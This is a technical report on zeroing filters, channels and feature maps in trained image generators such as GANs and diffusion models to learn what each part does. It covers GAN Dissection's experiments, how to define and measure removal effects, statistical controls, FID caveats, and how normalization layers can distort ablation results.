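# Zeroing filter weights to find out what the parts of a generative model do

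## What it means to zero part of a trained generator

An image generator is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose numerical settings, called weights, are learned from example images. To find out what one part of a trained generator contributes, researchers set that part's weights to zero, run the generator again on the same random inputs, and compare the new pictures with the old ones.

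In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) removed recurring blemishes from a generator's images by zeroing some of the channels in one layer. For each of the layer's 512 channels, they looked at the images, out of a sample of 1,000, that activated it most strongly. In about ten minutes, they flagged 20 channels whose top images looked visibly spoiled. They then set those 20 to zero without retraining. The blemishes disappeared, and the clean parts of the images stayed the same. The Fréchet Inception Distance, a standard statistical measure of how far generated images lie from real ones (lower is better), fell from 43.16 to 27.14, while zeroing 20 random channels left it at 43.17. These scores come from images chosen because they strongly activated the bad channels, so the improvement applies to the worst-affected images and not to the generator's average output.

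The random control rules out the explanation that switching off any 20 channels cleans up the pictures. These particular channels had something to do with the blemishes in this network. The experiment doesn't show whether a second generator of the same design would have such channels, or what in the design or the training produced them.

### Filters, feature maps and the other parts

Much of a typical image generator consists of convolutional layers. Such a layer takes in a stack of two-dimensional arrays of numbers and puts out a new stack. A *filter* is the set of weights that produces one array of the new stack. It has a small grid of weights, often 3×3, for each incoming array. The computer lays the grids over one position, multiplies every weight by the number beneath it, adds up all the products, and writes the sum at that position of the output. Then it moves along and does the same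 again. This sliding sum is the convolution, and the array that one filter produces for one input is its *feature map* (researchers also say "channel" or "unit"). In symbols, for filter *j* at position *p*:

y_j(p) = b_j + Σ_i Σ_k w_{j,i,k} · x_i(p + k)

Here x_i is the *i*-th incoming array, *k* runs over the cells of the grid, and the w's are the filter's weights. The *bias*, b_j, is a constant that the layer adds at every position. With 512 incoming arrays and 3×3 grids, one filter has 4,608 weights and a single bias. A nonlinear function usually follows, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Without it, a stack of convolutions would amount to a single weighted sum.

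If someone zeroes all 4,608 weights but not the bias, the formula still gives b_j everywhere, so the feature map is constant but not necessarily zero. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small classifier of handwritten digits without biases, so zeroing a unit's incoming weights amounted to deleting the unit. In VGG-19, a larger photograph classifier, they had to zero the biases too. Bau and colleagues set the feature maps to zero instead of the weights. That matches zeroing the filter only if no layer between the filter and those feature maps changes the zeros to other values, as normalization layers can when they rescale and shift feature maps.

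A *residual connection*, or skip connection, adds a block's input to its output, so if an experimenter zeroes everything the block computes, the input still passes unchanged to the next block. An *attention* layer mixes information between distant positions. For each position, it computes proportions from the content and uses them to blend the values from the other positions. In many text-to-image generators, attention is also how the prompt influences the picture. The layer's weights are in matrices instead of sliding grids, but an experimenter can zero them too. Anything that gets removed, from a single weight to a whole block, is called a *component*.

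### One pass or many steps

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, consists of two networks during training. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator classifies images as real or generated. Training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator misclassifies its images more often. After training, only the generator is needed, and it makes each image in a single pass from the first layer to the last.

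A generator usually works from coarse structure to fine detail. StyleGAN, a face generator from the chip company Nvidia, starts from a 4×4 array and repeatedly doubles the resolution, up to 1024×1024 pixels. It also injects random input at every resolution. According to the online guide *Making Anime Faces With StyleGAN*, this input may affect the length or colour of the hair at 32 pixels, and perhaps only how frizzy the strands are at 256 pixels. Bau and colleagues found a similar gradation in the feature maps of a GAN with 14 convolutional layers, trained on pictures of living rooms. Almost no channel matched any kind of object after the first layer. Many channels matched objects in layers 4 to 7, and from layer 10 onwards channels matched materials, edges and colours. A filter's layer therefore limits what removing it could plausibly change, and the last layer is an unlikely place to find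 the filters that produce a sofa.

Diffusion models work differently. Training adds random noise to real images and adjusts a network to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the network over and over, often for some tens of steps, taking a little of the noise away each time. Leaving aside any fresh noise that the program adds along the way, each step has the form

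x_{t−1} = F(x_t, t; W)

where x_t is the half-finished picture, *t* tells the network how noisy it is, and W is the full set of weights. W carries no subscript: the same weights serve at every step. Zeroing a filter replaces W by some W′ throughout, so in a run of 50 steps the filter is missing 50 times.

In a diffusion model, unlike in a GAN, zeroing a filter also changes the network's later inputs. The altered and original networks receive the same noise at the first step, but their outputs differ, so they receive different pictures from the second step on. The final image therefore reflects both the direct effect of the missing filter at each step and the changes carried over from earlier steps. A filter that matters only while the picture is still mostly noise could change the finished image a great deal, and so could one that matters only for the final details. To tell them apart, an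 experimenter can zero the weights for some steps and restore them for others. A description of an experiment on a diffusion model is therefore incomplete unless it says at which steps the filter was zeroed.

### Two meanings of "ablation"

Researchers call this kind of removal *ablation*, a word from surgery. Neuroscientists have long damaged or removed pieces of brain tissue to see what the animal can no longer do. Meyes and colleagues mention experiments that destroyed the cochlea in newborn cats and showed that the brain can compare sounds from the two ears well before the auditory pathways have matured. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), a theoretical paper on interpreting networks, describes the inference behind such experiments: if damaging a region impairs some behaviour, the region presumably takes part in producing it.

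Saying that a component is involved in a function is a weaker claim than saying that the function is located there, and the difference matters at least as much for artificial networks. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that early experiments with damaged networks mostly found *graceful degradation*, a gradual decline in performance as more units failed. Information in those networks was spread over many units, and when it is, knocking out one unit may reveal little about what that unit represents.

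Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, brought the word "ablation" into computing in the 1970s. Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025), in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife*, summarize his reasoning: even in a system that people have designed, nobody quite knows how much each module contributes, so removing one is a way to find out. In most machine-learning papers, an "ablation study" is now a table showing that the new part of a model was worth having, and the model's inventors usually produce it by *training another network* without that part. *Ablation of a Robot's Brain* (2018) already noted that this common practice differs from that of neuroscientists, because researchers change the structure of a network instead of cutting into a trained one.

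This report distinguishes two experiments. *Removal* means disabling a component of a trained network and running the network without further training. A *retraining comparison* means training networks from scratch, with and without the component, and comparing the results.

A part that can be left out before training with little loss may still be very sensitive to damage afterwards, as Hütten and colleagues found in object detection. They studied DETR, a network that draws boxes around the objects in a photograph. Its encoder, a stack of attention blocks, processes the image, and its decoder produces the boxes. DETR's inventors had found that leaving out all the encoder blocks before training lowered average precision by only 3.9 points, while taking the answer from the first decoder block instead of the last lowered it by 8.2. Hütten and colleagues therefore expected a trained DETR to be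 least sensitive to damage in the encoder's attention. They zeroed a random half of each component's weights, repeating this 100 times per component, and found the opposite. Damage to the encoder's attention lowered the score for the overlap between predicted and true boxes by 39 points, from a baseline of about 70, while the same damage to the decoder's attention to the image lowered it by 26.

The 3.9 and the 39 can't be compared directly, because the scores measure different things and zeroing half of the attention weights isn't the same operation as deleting whole blocks. The reversal of the ranking is harder to dismiss. A likely reason is that a network trained without an encoder learns to compensate with its other parts, while a finished network that loses half of its encoder's attention weights has no chance to adjust.

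### Probing is not pruning

Setting weights to zero is also the basic step in *pruning*, which engineers use to make networks smaller and reduce the computation needed to run them. The zeros alone save very little, because a computer still stores and multiplies them unless the software or hardware can skip them. Meyes and colleagues point out that pruning uses the same operation for a different purpose.

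Their digit classifier got 94.6% of the test digits right and had 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing unit 12 lowered accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, and the network lost most of its ability to recognize the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9. Removing unit 6 lowered accuracy by only 1.4 points. An engineer who wants a smaller network deletes unit 6, along with three others like it, and keeps unit 12. Someone who wants to know how the network recognizes digits will be much more interested in unit 12, and will be puzzled that removing unit 6 changed so little.

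Pruning and probing also differ in whether the network should be trained further after filters are zeroed. Meyes and colleagues also zeroed filters in VGG-19 and then retrained the network, which recovered most of its lost accuracy within a single round, even after severe damage to a layer. This recovery helps pruning, but it would spoil the evidence in a probing experiment because retraining has rebuilt the lost function out of other filters.

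Repair falls somewhere between the two. *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* (2021) automates the clean-up that Bau and colleagues did by hand. It scores each channel by how well its activity overlaps with the defective regions of bad images, then suppresses the worst channels one layer at a time, again without retraining. The pictures improve whether or not anyone understands why those channels were bad.

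### Two claims that sound alike

Suppose that a zeroing experiment on a generator has worked: the component is off and the output property (the measurable feature of the pictures that the experimenter set out to explain) has changed. It is tempting to write "this component causes the property". That sentence can mean either of two things:

- This trained network uses this component for this property.
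- Networks built with this component come to have this property.

Zeroing part of a trained network gives direct evidence about that network. A claim about networks built a certain way concerns what training tends to produce, so the natural evidence for it comes from training networks with different designs and comparing them. *GAN Dissection* does both. In one of the variants it compares, the discriminator also received statistics about the whole batch of images, and the resulting generator had over 40% more types of objects, parts and materials that matched some channel. Zeroing parts of the finished generator could not have tested the effect of this change, because the added part was in the discriminator.

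Training a generator with a different design can have a very different effect from zeroing part of a trained one, as StyleGAN's best-known flaw shows. Most StyleGAN images contain a blob that looks like a drop of water. In *Analyzing and Improving the Image Quality of StyleGAN*, Karras, Laine and colleagues traced the blob to the way the design normalizes feature maps. The blob disappeared when they trained a generator with a different scheme, which is evidence about the design. In *Systematic Analysis and Removal of Circular Artifacts for StyleGAN*, Tan, Wen and Yang (2021) instead zeroed a channel in a trained StyleGAN. They chose the channel that was most active at the blob, in an early layer with 8×8 feature maps. The blob moved to another place in the picture, and when they zeroed the most active channel there, it moved again.

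Removing the blob that way might have damaged the images, had it worked. In perhaps one image in a thousand, StyleGAN happens not to form the blob. Karras, Laine and colleagues (2020), in their *Supplemental Material*, show one of these images, a badly corrupted face, next to a normal one. They interpret this to mean that the trained generator depends on the blob, even though a generator of a slightly different design doesn't need it.

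## Stating the claim and measuring the output property

A zeroing experiment can provide evidence about the claim "this generator uses these filters for trees" because the claim is about one trained network. But almost any result would fit this wording, since it doesn't specify which pictures it covers, how many trees have to disappear, or whether switching off any other filters would also remove some trees. A testable version names the component, the output property, the population of inputs and the comparison. For a generator of church pictures, one testable claim is that zeroing these 20 channels in layer 4 lowers the share of pixels that show trees, on average over random inputs, by more than zeroing 20 random channels of that layer.

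Researchers often claim more than they tested. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) want researchers to state their *estimand*, the exact quantity that would answer their question. They annotated 186 claims from 50 papers on the insides of neural networks and found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence. The count depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so it measures loose wording more than wrong results. They say an ablation supports a claim about the average change in some measure over a set of inputs.

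### The removal effect

Let z stand for everything that varies from one picture to the next: the generator's random input numbers, any noise that the program injects later, and the prompt if there is one. G(z) is the intact network's picture, and G′(z) is the picture from the same network without the component. The function m measures the output property, for instance as the fraction of pixels that show trees. The *removal effect* is

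Δ = E_z[ m(G′(z)) − m(G(z)) ]

where E_z means the average over the population of inputs. With n inputs, the estimate of Δ is the mean of the n differences d_i = m(G′(z_i)) − m(G(z_i)). Its standard error is s/√n, where s is the standard deviation of those differences.

Both pictures in a pair come from the same z, which saves a lot of computing. Church pictures vary widely in how many trees they contain, and most of that variation cancels within a pair. Suppose the tree share has the same variance σ² with and without the component, and the two shares have correlation ρ. The difference within a pair then has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ), compared with 2σ² for pictures from unrelated seeds. At ρ = 0.9, a hundred pairs estimate the average difference as precisely as a thousand unrelated pictures of each kind.

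An experimenter can run a generator on the same input with and without a component. Joshi and colleagues still class claims about single inputs as the hardest to support, because someone has to specify what stays fixed while the component changes. For a generator, all of z should stay fixed. If a diffusion program draws fresh noise at every step and the experimenter fixes only the starting noise, the two pictures will differ even when no component is removed. A quick check is to run the intact network twice on the same z; the difference between the outputs should be practically zero.

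A filter that adds trees to half of the pictures and suppresses them in the other half could have an average removal effect of zero, so the report should also include the spread of the d_i. The population matters too, because results from zeroing hold only for the kinds of input tested. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) make the same point in *How to use and interpret activation patching* about a related technique, which replaces a network's internal values with values from another input.

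### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A component is *necessary* for a property, on a given population of inputs, to the extent that the property disappears when the component is removed. It is *sufficient* to the extent that the property remains when all the other components are removed. *Specificity* is the degree to which removing the component changes this property without changing others.

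A classifier provides an unusually clean example of all of these. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) zeroed channels in the last convolutional layer of a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. They ranked the layer's 512 channels by how much removing each one reduced the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes. The top four responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Zeroing those four lowered accuracy from 81.4% to 64.0%. Zeroing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the 20 together are nearly necessary. When the researchers kept those 20 and zeroed the other 492, accuracy was still 77.7%, so the 20 are also nearly sufficient within that layer, though they still depend on all the earlier layers.

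Removing the 20 channels lowered accuracy over all 365 classes only from 53.3% to 52.6%, which is some evidence that the effect is specific. But an average over so many classes can hide large losses in a few of them. If five other snowy scenes had each lost 50 points, the average would have dropped by about the same amount. A specificity test should therefore include the properties most likely to share the component.

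Zeroing everything except the suspected part is a general test of sufficiency, and *Retrieval and competition* (2026) applies it to a model of proteins. Heimersheim and Nanda use two imaginary circuits to show that necessity doesn't imply sufficiency, or the reverse. To adapt their example to a generator, suppose a window appears whenever channel A *or* channel B is active. If both are active, removing A changes nothing, although A alone would have been enough. Now suppose a window needs both A *and* B. Removing either one deletes the window, and neither can produce it alone. Removing only one channel at a time will therefore identify both channels in the "and" case and neither in the "or" case.

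### Matching channels to objects

*GAN Dissection* is still the clearest worked example for generators. It studies Progressive GAN, a predecessor of StyleGAN, trained on scenes such as churches, kitchens and conference rooms. The component is a set of channels in one layer, and the output property is the area of the picture that some class of object covers. Bau and colleagues measured that area with a segmentation network, which labels every pixel with the kind of thing it shows.

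They began by looking for channels whose activity coincides with an object. They enlarged each feature map to the size of the picture, marked the positions where its value exceeded a threshold, and compared the marked region with the pixels that the segmenter labelled as, say, "table". The score is the *intersection over union*, or IoU:

IoU = (area both marked and labelled) / (area marked or labelled or both)

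with both areas averaged over many pictures. A score of 0 means no overlap and 1 means a perfect match. They set each threshold at the value that made the marked region most informative about the labels, using separate pictures for this choice. The best table channel in a dining-room generator scored 0.34, although the tables varied in colour, material and viewpoint. It had company, since 31 of the layer's 512 channels matched tables or parts of tables. In a living-room generator, 65 of 512 matched sofas.

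Bau and colleagues also checked the labels against people's descriptions. Human annotators gave a consistent name to 201 of the living-room generator's 512 channels. The automatic method confidently labelled 154 of these and chose the same word as the annotators for 104. Most of the remaining labels were near misses, such as "curtain" for "window". One larger disagreement shows that a channel's top pictures can give a misleading idea of what it usually does. People who saw the 20 pictures that activated the channel most called it a sofa channel, while the algorithm, which had 1,000 pictures, labelled it a ceiling channel.

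Even a good match is only a correlation. In a kitchen generator, Bau and colleagues found a channel whose peak activity predicts with 78.2% accuracy whether the picture will contain a large window. But the channel had low activity in some pictures with large windows, so other channels can evidently produce windows too.

### Switching channels off and on

To test for causation rather than only correlation, *GAN Dissection* intervenes on the feature maps. Here r is the chosen channels' feature maps, r_rest is the other feature maps in that layer, and f is the rest of the network. The original image is x = f(r, r_rest). Removal sets r to zero, which gives x_off = f(0, r_rest). Insertion sets r to k, which gives x_on = f(k, r_rest), where k holds each channel's average value at places where the object appears.

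An experimenter can zero a feature map at only a few positions to erase one tree from a picture, whereas zeroing a filter's weights removes the filter everywhere.

Bau and colleagues summarize the result as an *average causal effect*. With s(x) for the presence of the object in picture x, it is

δ = E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x_off)]

divided by the object's usual frequency, so that rare and common objects are comparable. This is not the removal effect. Adding and subtracting the intact picture shows what it contains:

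δ = (E[s(x_on)] − E[s(x)]) + (E[s(x)] − E[s(x_off)])

The left bracket is the gain from forcing the channels on, and the right bracket is the loss from switching them off, which is the removal effect with its sign reversed. A set of channels that creates many doors when forced on, but whose removal deletes none, could therefore score higher than a set whose removal deletes every door. The results need to report the loss separately to show what the network ordinarily uses.

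Unlike removal, insertion can reveal the contexts in which channels are sufficient to produce an object. When Bau and colleagues forced 20 door channels on at one position, a door appeared if the position lay on a building, especially where there was already a window. Its size and style suited the building. Nothing appeared on a tree or in the sky. The door channels are sufficient for a door only in a suitable context, so a claim of sufficiency has to include where in the picture it applies.

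Choosing the channels is a problem in itself, because a layer of 512 channels has more than 10^35 subsets of size 20. Bau and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no choice with a dial α_u between 0 and 1 for each channel *u*. A partial removal multiplies the channel's feature map by 1 − α_u. A partial insertion mixes the original values with k in the proportions 1 − α_u and α_u. They then adjusted all the dials by gradient descent to minimize

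−δ(α) + λ‖α‖₂

Here ‖α‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared dials, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Turning up a dial increases the penalty, so the dial of a channel that contributes little to δ drifts towards zero. Most dials don't reach exactly zero, so the researchers kept only the 20 largest. The number 20 is a convention for comparing objects and generators, not evidence that an object depends on 20 channels. Channels picked this way removed more trees than channels picked by IoU.

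Even the simpler IoU ranking works fairly well. Bau and colleagues zeroed the 20 channels in a church generator that best matched trees, and the number of tree pixels fell by 53.3% over 10,000 randomly generated pictures. This is a removal effect as defined above, measured on the generator's ordinary output. Nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so the channels contribute a lot to trees but aren't strictly necessary for them.

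The buildings looked unchanged, and walls and windows appeared where trees had stood in front of them. This complicates measuring specificity. If trees vanish, their pixels must show something else, so the building area may well grow even if the channels have nothing to do with buildings. It is fairer to compare buildings only at pixels that showed no tree in the original picture.

### Measuring the blemishes

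Blemishes have no label in a segmenter, so for its repair experiment *GAN Dissection* relies on the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017) introduced. *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison* (2025) describes the usual recipe. One passes real and generated pictures through an image classifier, takes the list of numbers from its final layer for each picture, and fits a multivariate Gaussian, the many-dimensional bell curve, to each collection. The FID is the distance between the two curves:

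FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^{1/2})

The μ's are the average lists for real and generated pictures, the Σ's are their covariance matrices, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. FID is 0 when the two curves are identical. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) notes that the usual estimate has a substantial bias in finite samples. Two FIDs are therefore worth comparing only if they come from equal numbers of pictures. FID is computed on a whole set of pictures, so there are no per-picture differences to average. An experimenter can still generate both sets from the same seeds and resample those seeds to see how much the gap between the FIDs varies.

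Bau and colleagues compared 50,000 real pictures with 10,000 generated ones to measure the fall from 43.16 to 27.14 after zeroing the 20 flagged channels. They also collected 20,000 human judgements on whether the altered picture looked more realistic than the original. People preferred the altered picture 72.4% of the time. When random channels were zeroed instead, they preferred it 49.9% of the time, about what chance would give.

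The experiment used 10,000 pictures chosen for high activity in the flagged channels, so it supports only the claim that switching these channels off improves a picture when they are strongly active. The score of 43.16 is the FID of the generator's selected pictures, not of its normal output. The selected pictures are less varied, which can raise the FID even without any blemishes.

The selection also weakens the random control. The flagged channels were chosen for being active on these pictures, whereas the 20 random channels were probably closer to their usual levels, so zeroing the random ones removed less signal. A better control would use channels that are equally active on the same pictures, though it probably wouldn't overturn the result, since removing more signal at random tends to make pictures worse. *Automatic Correction of Internal Units in Generative Neural Networks* reports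 such harm on pictures that people had labelled as defective. Random removal raised the FID from 46.95 to 53.43 for churches, from 36.16 to 42.10 for faces and from 61.17 to 67.46 for bedrooms. Removing channels chosen by an automatic, FID-based version of the original method lowered the FID for churches and bedrooms but raised it to 44.37 for faces. Later automatic searches have tried to choose channels better.

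*On the Units of GANs* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019), a short summary of the same work, gives different figures for the same design: an FID of 52.87 before the repair, 32.11 after it, and 52.27 with random channels removed. The starting FID is almost ten points higher, but it falls by nearly the same proportion, 39% against 37%. The before-and-after comparison seems more reliable here than the absolute scores.

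### Why the chairs stayed

In a conference-room generator, Bau and colleagues searched for 20 channels for each of several objects and zeroed each set in turn. Over 1,000 random pictures, most of the people, curtains and windows disappeared. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but seldom vanished. (The paper again calls the result an average causal effect, but here it means only the share of pixels removed.)

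The researchers suggest that the difference reflects how optional the generator has learned each object to be. A conference room more or less has to contain chairs, but it may or may not contain people. They support this with windows, which were easy to remove from conference rooms but as hard to remove from bedrooms as chairs were from conference rooms. They note that building codes require bedrooms to have windows, and the generator seems to have learned that bedrooms have them.

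That idea is plausible, but the fixed limit of 20 channels could also explain the result. If the chairs depend on 60 channels, zeroing 20 leaves 40 to draw somewhat smaller chairs. The counts of 31 table channels and 65 sofa channels come from other generators, but they show that such numbers are realistic. The two explanations may overlap, because a network could well use more channels for something it has to draw in every picture.

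The two explanations make different predictions about what happens as more channels are removed. If too few were removed before, the chairs should eventually disappear and leave a believable empty room. If the generator has never learned a conference room without chairs, the image should degrade before the chairs disappear, or something chair-like should remain. In some scenes, paintings replaced the missing windows, which fits the idea that the network had learned to put *something* on the wall. The second explanation also implies that the objects that are hard to remove are those present in nearly all the training pictures of a scene, which anyone with the training set could check by counting. The strongest test would be to train new generators on conference rooms while controlling the share of rooms without chairs.

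### Controls

The minimum comparison is with randomly chosen components, which should match the chosen ones in number, layer and size, including how active the channels are on the test pictures. One random set isn't enough, because it doesn't show how much random sets differ. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) states that the smallest possible p-value in tests of this kind is 1/(B + 1), where B is the number of random draws. If the chosen channels have a larger effect than each of 20 random sets, p is 1/21, just under 0.05.

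The paper's title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many spots in its brain without correcting for their number, so some seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. Testing each channel in a layer of 512 risks the same mistake. If none of them affected trees, tests at the 5% level would still flag about 26. The crudest correction divides the level by the number of tests, which here requires a p-value below 0.0001. It is often easier to select channels using one set of pictures, then test them together once on new pictures. Bau and colleagues did this for the ski resorts, ranking channels on training photographs and measuring the damage on others.

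Almost every filter in a trained network does something, so with enough pictures even a trivial effect will be statistically significant. Comparing the size of the effect with that of random components is more informative. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also recommends running the entire analysis on a network with random weights. An untrained church generator draws no trees, so any "tree channels" that the matching procedure finds there are artifacts of the procedure.

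The experimenter should also measure properties that ought to stay the same, and should name them before looking at the results. For the tree channels, these might include the area of sky, the overall brightness and the sharpness of the buildings. Later experiments have measured clear changes in properties that should have stayed the same. The experimenter should also check that the result holds for several batches of seeds, and should repeat the search for channels if it starts from random values.

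The automatic scorer may be the least reliable part of the measurement. The segmenter that Bau and colleagues used reaches an average IoU of only 23.4% on objects, although it may do better on common things such as trees. It was also trained on real photographs, and a removal can produce pictures unlike any photograph. If the trees turn into green smears that the segmenter no longer recognizes, the tree count falls as if the trees had gone. Bau and colleagues had a similar problem with an older bedroom generator, where the segmenter reported sky, ground and buildings indoors because the pictures were distorted. They ignored the channels that were most active in unrealistic pictures. That isn't an option when the removal itself causes the distortion, so people who don't know which pictures come from the altered network should score a sample by eye.

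FID needs the same caution. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026) reports that real photographs held back from ImageNet, a standard collection, score 1.68 against the training photographs, while many recent generators score about 1.5 or lower. Lower scores are better, so these generators outscore real photographs even though their pictures are still clearly distinguishable from them. The paper proposes combining distances from six image networks, and a repair that improves only one of these distances would deserve some suspicion.

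## What zeroing a filter does to the signal

The removal effect is meaningful only if zeroing the weights removes the component, and often it doesn't. Depending on which operations follow the filter, later layers may receive zeros, a constant, random noise, or a stronger signal than the channel normally produces.

The simplest case is a single channel with no normalization around it:

y = w ∗ x + b

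a = φ(y)

z = v ∗ a + (contributions of the other channels)

Here w ∗ x is the filter's sliding sum, b its bias, φ the nonlinearity and *a* the finished feature map. The next layer convolves *a* with its own weights for this channel, v. "Zeroing the filter" can then mean any of four operations:

- *Zeroing the weights only* leaves y = b at every position, so the feature map is the constant φ(b).
- *Zeroing the weights and the bias* gives the constant φ(0).
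- *Zeroing the feature map* sets *a* to 0, whatever the filter computed.
- *Zeroing the next layer's weights* sets v to 0. The feature map stays as it was, but the next layer ignores it.

Suppose φ is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Then φ(0) = 0, so zeroing a filter's weights and bias is the same as zeroing its feature map. *Domino Saliency Metrics* (2022) lists other operations that turn zero into zero, including max pooling and average pooling. The sigmoid, which maps every number to a value between 0 and 1, instead turns 0 into 0.5. With the ReLU, zeroing only the weights also gives a feature map of zeros if the bias is zero or negative. If the bias is 0.5, the feature map is 0.5 everywhere.

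A constant channel is mostly harmless. *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (2018) deletes such channels and adds their contribution to the next layer's bias. This gives the same result as keeping them, except near the border, where programs usually pad the array with zeros. Suppose the constant is 0.5 and the next layer has a 3×3 grid with 0.1 in every cell. In the interior, all nine cells lie over the constant and the contribution is 0.45. Along an edge, only six do, which gives 0.30, and in a corner four, which gives 0.20. Zeroing the weights alone could therefore leave a faint frame around the picture that is unrelated to what the filter detects.

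Zeroing the next layer's weights has the same effect as zeroing the feature map only if no other layer uses that map. In StyleGAN2, Karras and colleagues' redesign of StyleGAN, the last feature maps at each resolution also go to a small layer that turns them into colours, and the final picture is the sum of these colour images. If an experimenter zeroes only the next convolution's weights for a channel, the channel still contributes colour at its own resolution. The same happens in a U-Net, the convolutional network in many diffusion models, where skip connections copy early feature maps to much later layers. Cutting one route at a time can be useful, though, because it shows which routes matter.

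### Batch normalization can switch the channel on

Most generators also contain normalization layers, which subtract a mean, divide by a standard deviation, and then apply a learned scale γ and shift β:

ŷ = γ · (y − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. Wu and He (2018) point out in *Group Normalization* that the common kinds of normalization all have this form and differ mainly in which values they use to compute μ and σ².

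In batch normalization, each channel has its own μ and σ². During training, they come from the current batch of pictures. At inference, when the finished network is in use, they are fixed numbers stored from training. In *Batch Normalization*, Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) put the normalization directly before the nonlinearity and note that a filter's bias is redundant there, because subtracting the mean cancels it.

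Suppose a channel has no bias, a scale of 1, a shift of 0.1, a stored mean of −2 and a stored standard deviation of 0.5. Zeroing the filter makes y = 0, which the normalization layer turns into

1 · (0 − (−2)) / 0.5 + 0.1 = 4.1

at every position. The intact channel's normalized values average 0.1 with a standard deviation of 1, so 4.1 is four standard deviations above the average. If the values follow a bell curve, the intact channel gets that high at about 3 positions in 100,000. The experimenter meant to switch the channel off and has switched it fully on, everywhere in the picture. With a stored mean of +2, the result would have been −3.9, which the ReLU turns into 0, and the channel really would be off.

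Other ways of zeroing the same channel give other constants:

| What the experimenter sets to zero | Value that reaches the ReLU |
|---|---|
| The filter's weights | 4.1 |
| The weights and the shift β | 4.0 |
| The scale γ | 0.1 |
| The scale γ and the shift β | 0 |
| The weights, with the network in training mode | 0.1 |
| The weights, after folding | 4.1 |
| The weights and the bias, after folding | 0 |

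According to *Domino Saliency Metrics*, a zeroed channel can come out of batch normalization with a non-zero value unless the biases are also zeroed. Zeroing β isn't enough here, because the stored mean still produces an output of 4.0. Zeroing both γ and β makes the output zero whatever the stored mean is. Zeroing only γ replaces the channel with β, its usual average at that point, instead of removing it.

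In training mode, the batch-normalization layer computes the zeroed channel's mean from the current batch. The channel is constant, so it equals its mean, the fraction is zero, and only β remains. But training mode also makes each picture depend on the others in its batch, and it overwrites the stored statistics. *The Generalization-Stability Tradeoff In Neural Network Pruning* (2019) describes experiments that temporarily zeroed filters during training. One version zeroed only the weights. Another also zeroed the batch-normalization scale and shift. In that version, the researchers saved the stored mean and standard deviation beforehand and restored them afterwards.

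*Folding* speeds up a finished network by merging each batch-normalization layer into the convolution before it, as *Holistic Filter Pruning for Efficient Deep Neural Networks* (2020) explains. Ignoring ε, the merged filter has weights γw/σ and bias β + γ(b − μ)/σ, which is 4.1 in the example. The ordinary and folded copies of a generator produce the same pictures when intact, but zeroing "the weights and the bias" of the same channel gives 4.1 in the ordinary copy and 0 in the folded one.

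If the filter has a redundant bias, zeroing it along with the weights can disturb the network more than zeroing the weights alone. Suppose the bias is −2, and the stored mean is −2 only because of that bias. Zeroing only the weights leaves y = −2, which normalization turns into 0.1, the channel's average. Zeroing the bias too gives y = 0, which normalization turns into 4.1.

Removing channels also changes the inputs to later batch-normalization layers, whose stored statistics were computed on the intact network. *Soft Masking for Cost-Constrained Channel Pruning* (2022) cites earlier work that found it necessary to update these statistics before judging a pruned network. Updating them makes sense in pruning, but in a probing experiment it changes what is measured, because it lets the rest of the network adjust to the removal. *Rethinking "Batch" in BatchNorm* (2021) treats computing the stored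 statistics as a form of training. The effect of removal should therefore be measured with the original statistics, and any result with updated ones reported alongside it as a separate measurement.

### Group and instance normalization

Group normalization computes one mean and one variance for a whole group of channels in a single picture, and it does so at inference as well as in training. Zeroing one channel therefore changes the others in its group. Suppose a group has four channels, each with mean zero, and their variances are 1, 1, 1 and 9. The variance of the group is

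(1 + 1 + 1 + 9) / 4 = 3

If the experimenter zeroes the last channel, the divisor falls by half, from √3 to √0.75, so the values in the other three channels double. Any change in the picture could then come from the loss of the last channel or the amplification of the other three.

Zeroing one filter usually has only a small effect on the other channels in its normalization group. Wu and He use 32 groups by default, which makes 16 channels per group in a layer of 512. If all 16 have mean zero and equal variance, zeroing one amplifies the other 15 by only about 3%. But experimenters tend to pick channels because they are strongly active, and removing those amplifies the rest of the group most. Random control channels should therefore account for about the same share of their groups' variance as the channels being tested. Another option is to zero the feature map after normalization, which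 leaves the other channels in that layer unchanged.

Instance normalization treats each channel of each picture separately, so removing one channel doesn't rescale the others at that step. It also cancels changes in a channel's scale. Halving a filter's weights and bias halves y everywhere, along with its mean and standard deviation, so the normalized result stays the same apart from the tiny effect of ε. For a channel with a standard deviation of 1, and with ε = 0.00001 as in Wu and He's sample code, an experimenter would have to shrink the filter to about 0.3% of its size before the normalized signal fell to 70%. At exactly zero, the signal vanishes and only the shift is left. Someone who turns such a filter down gradually will therefore see almost no effect and then a sudden drop, which they could easily mistake for a threshold in how the generator uses the feature.

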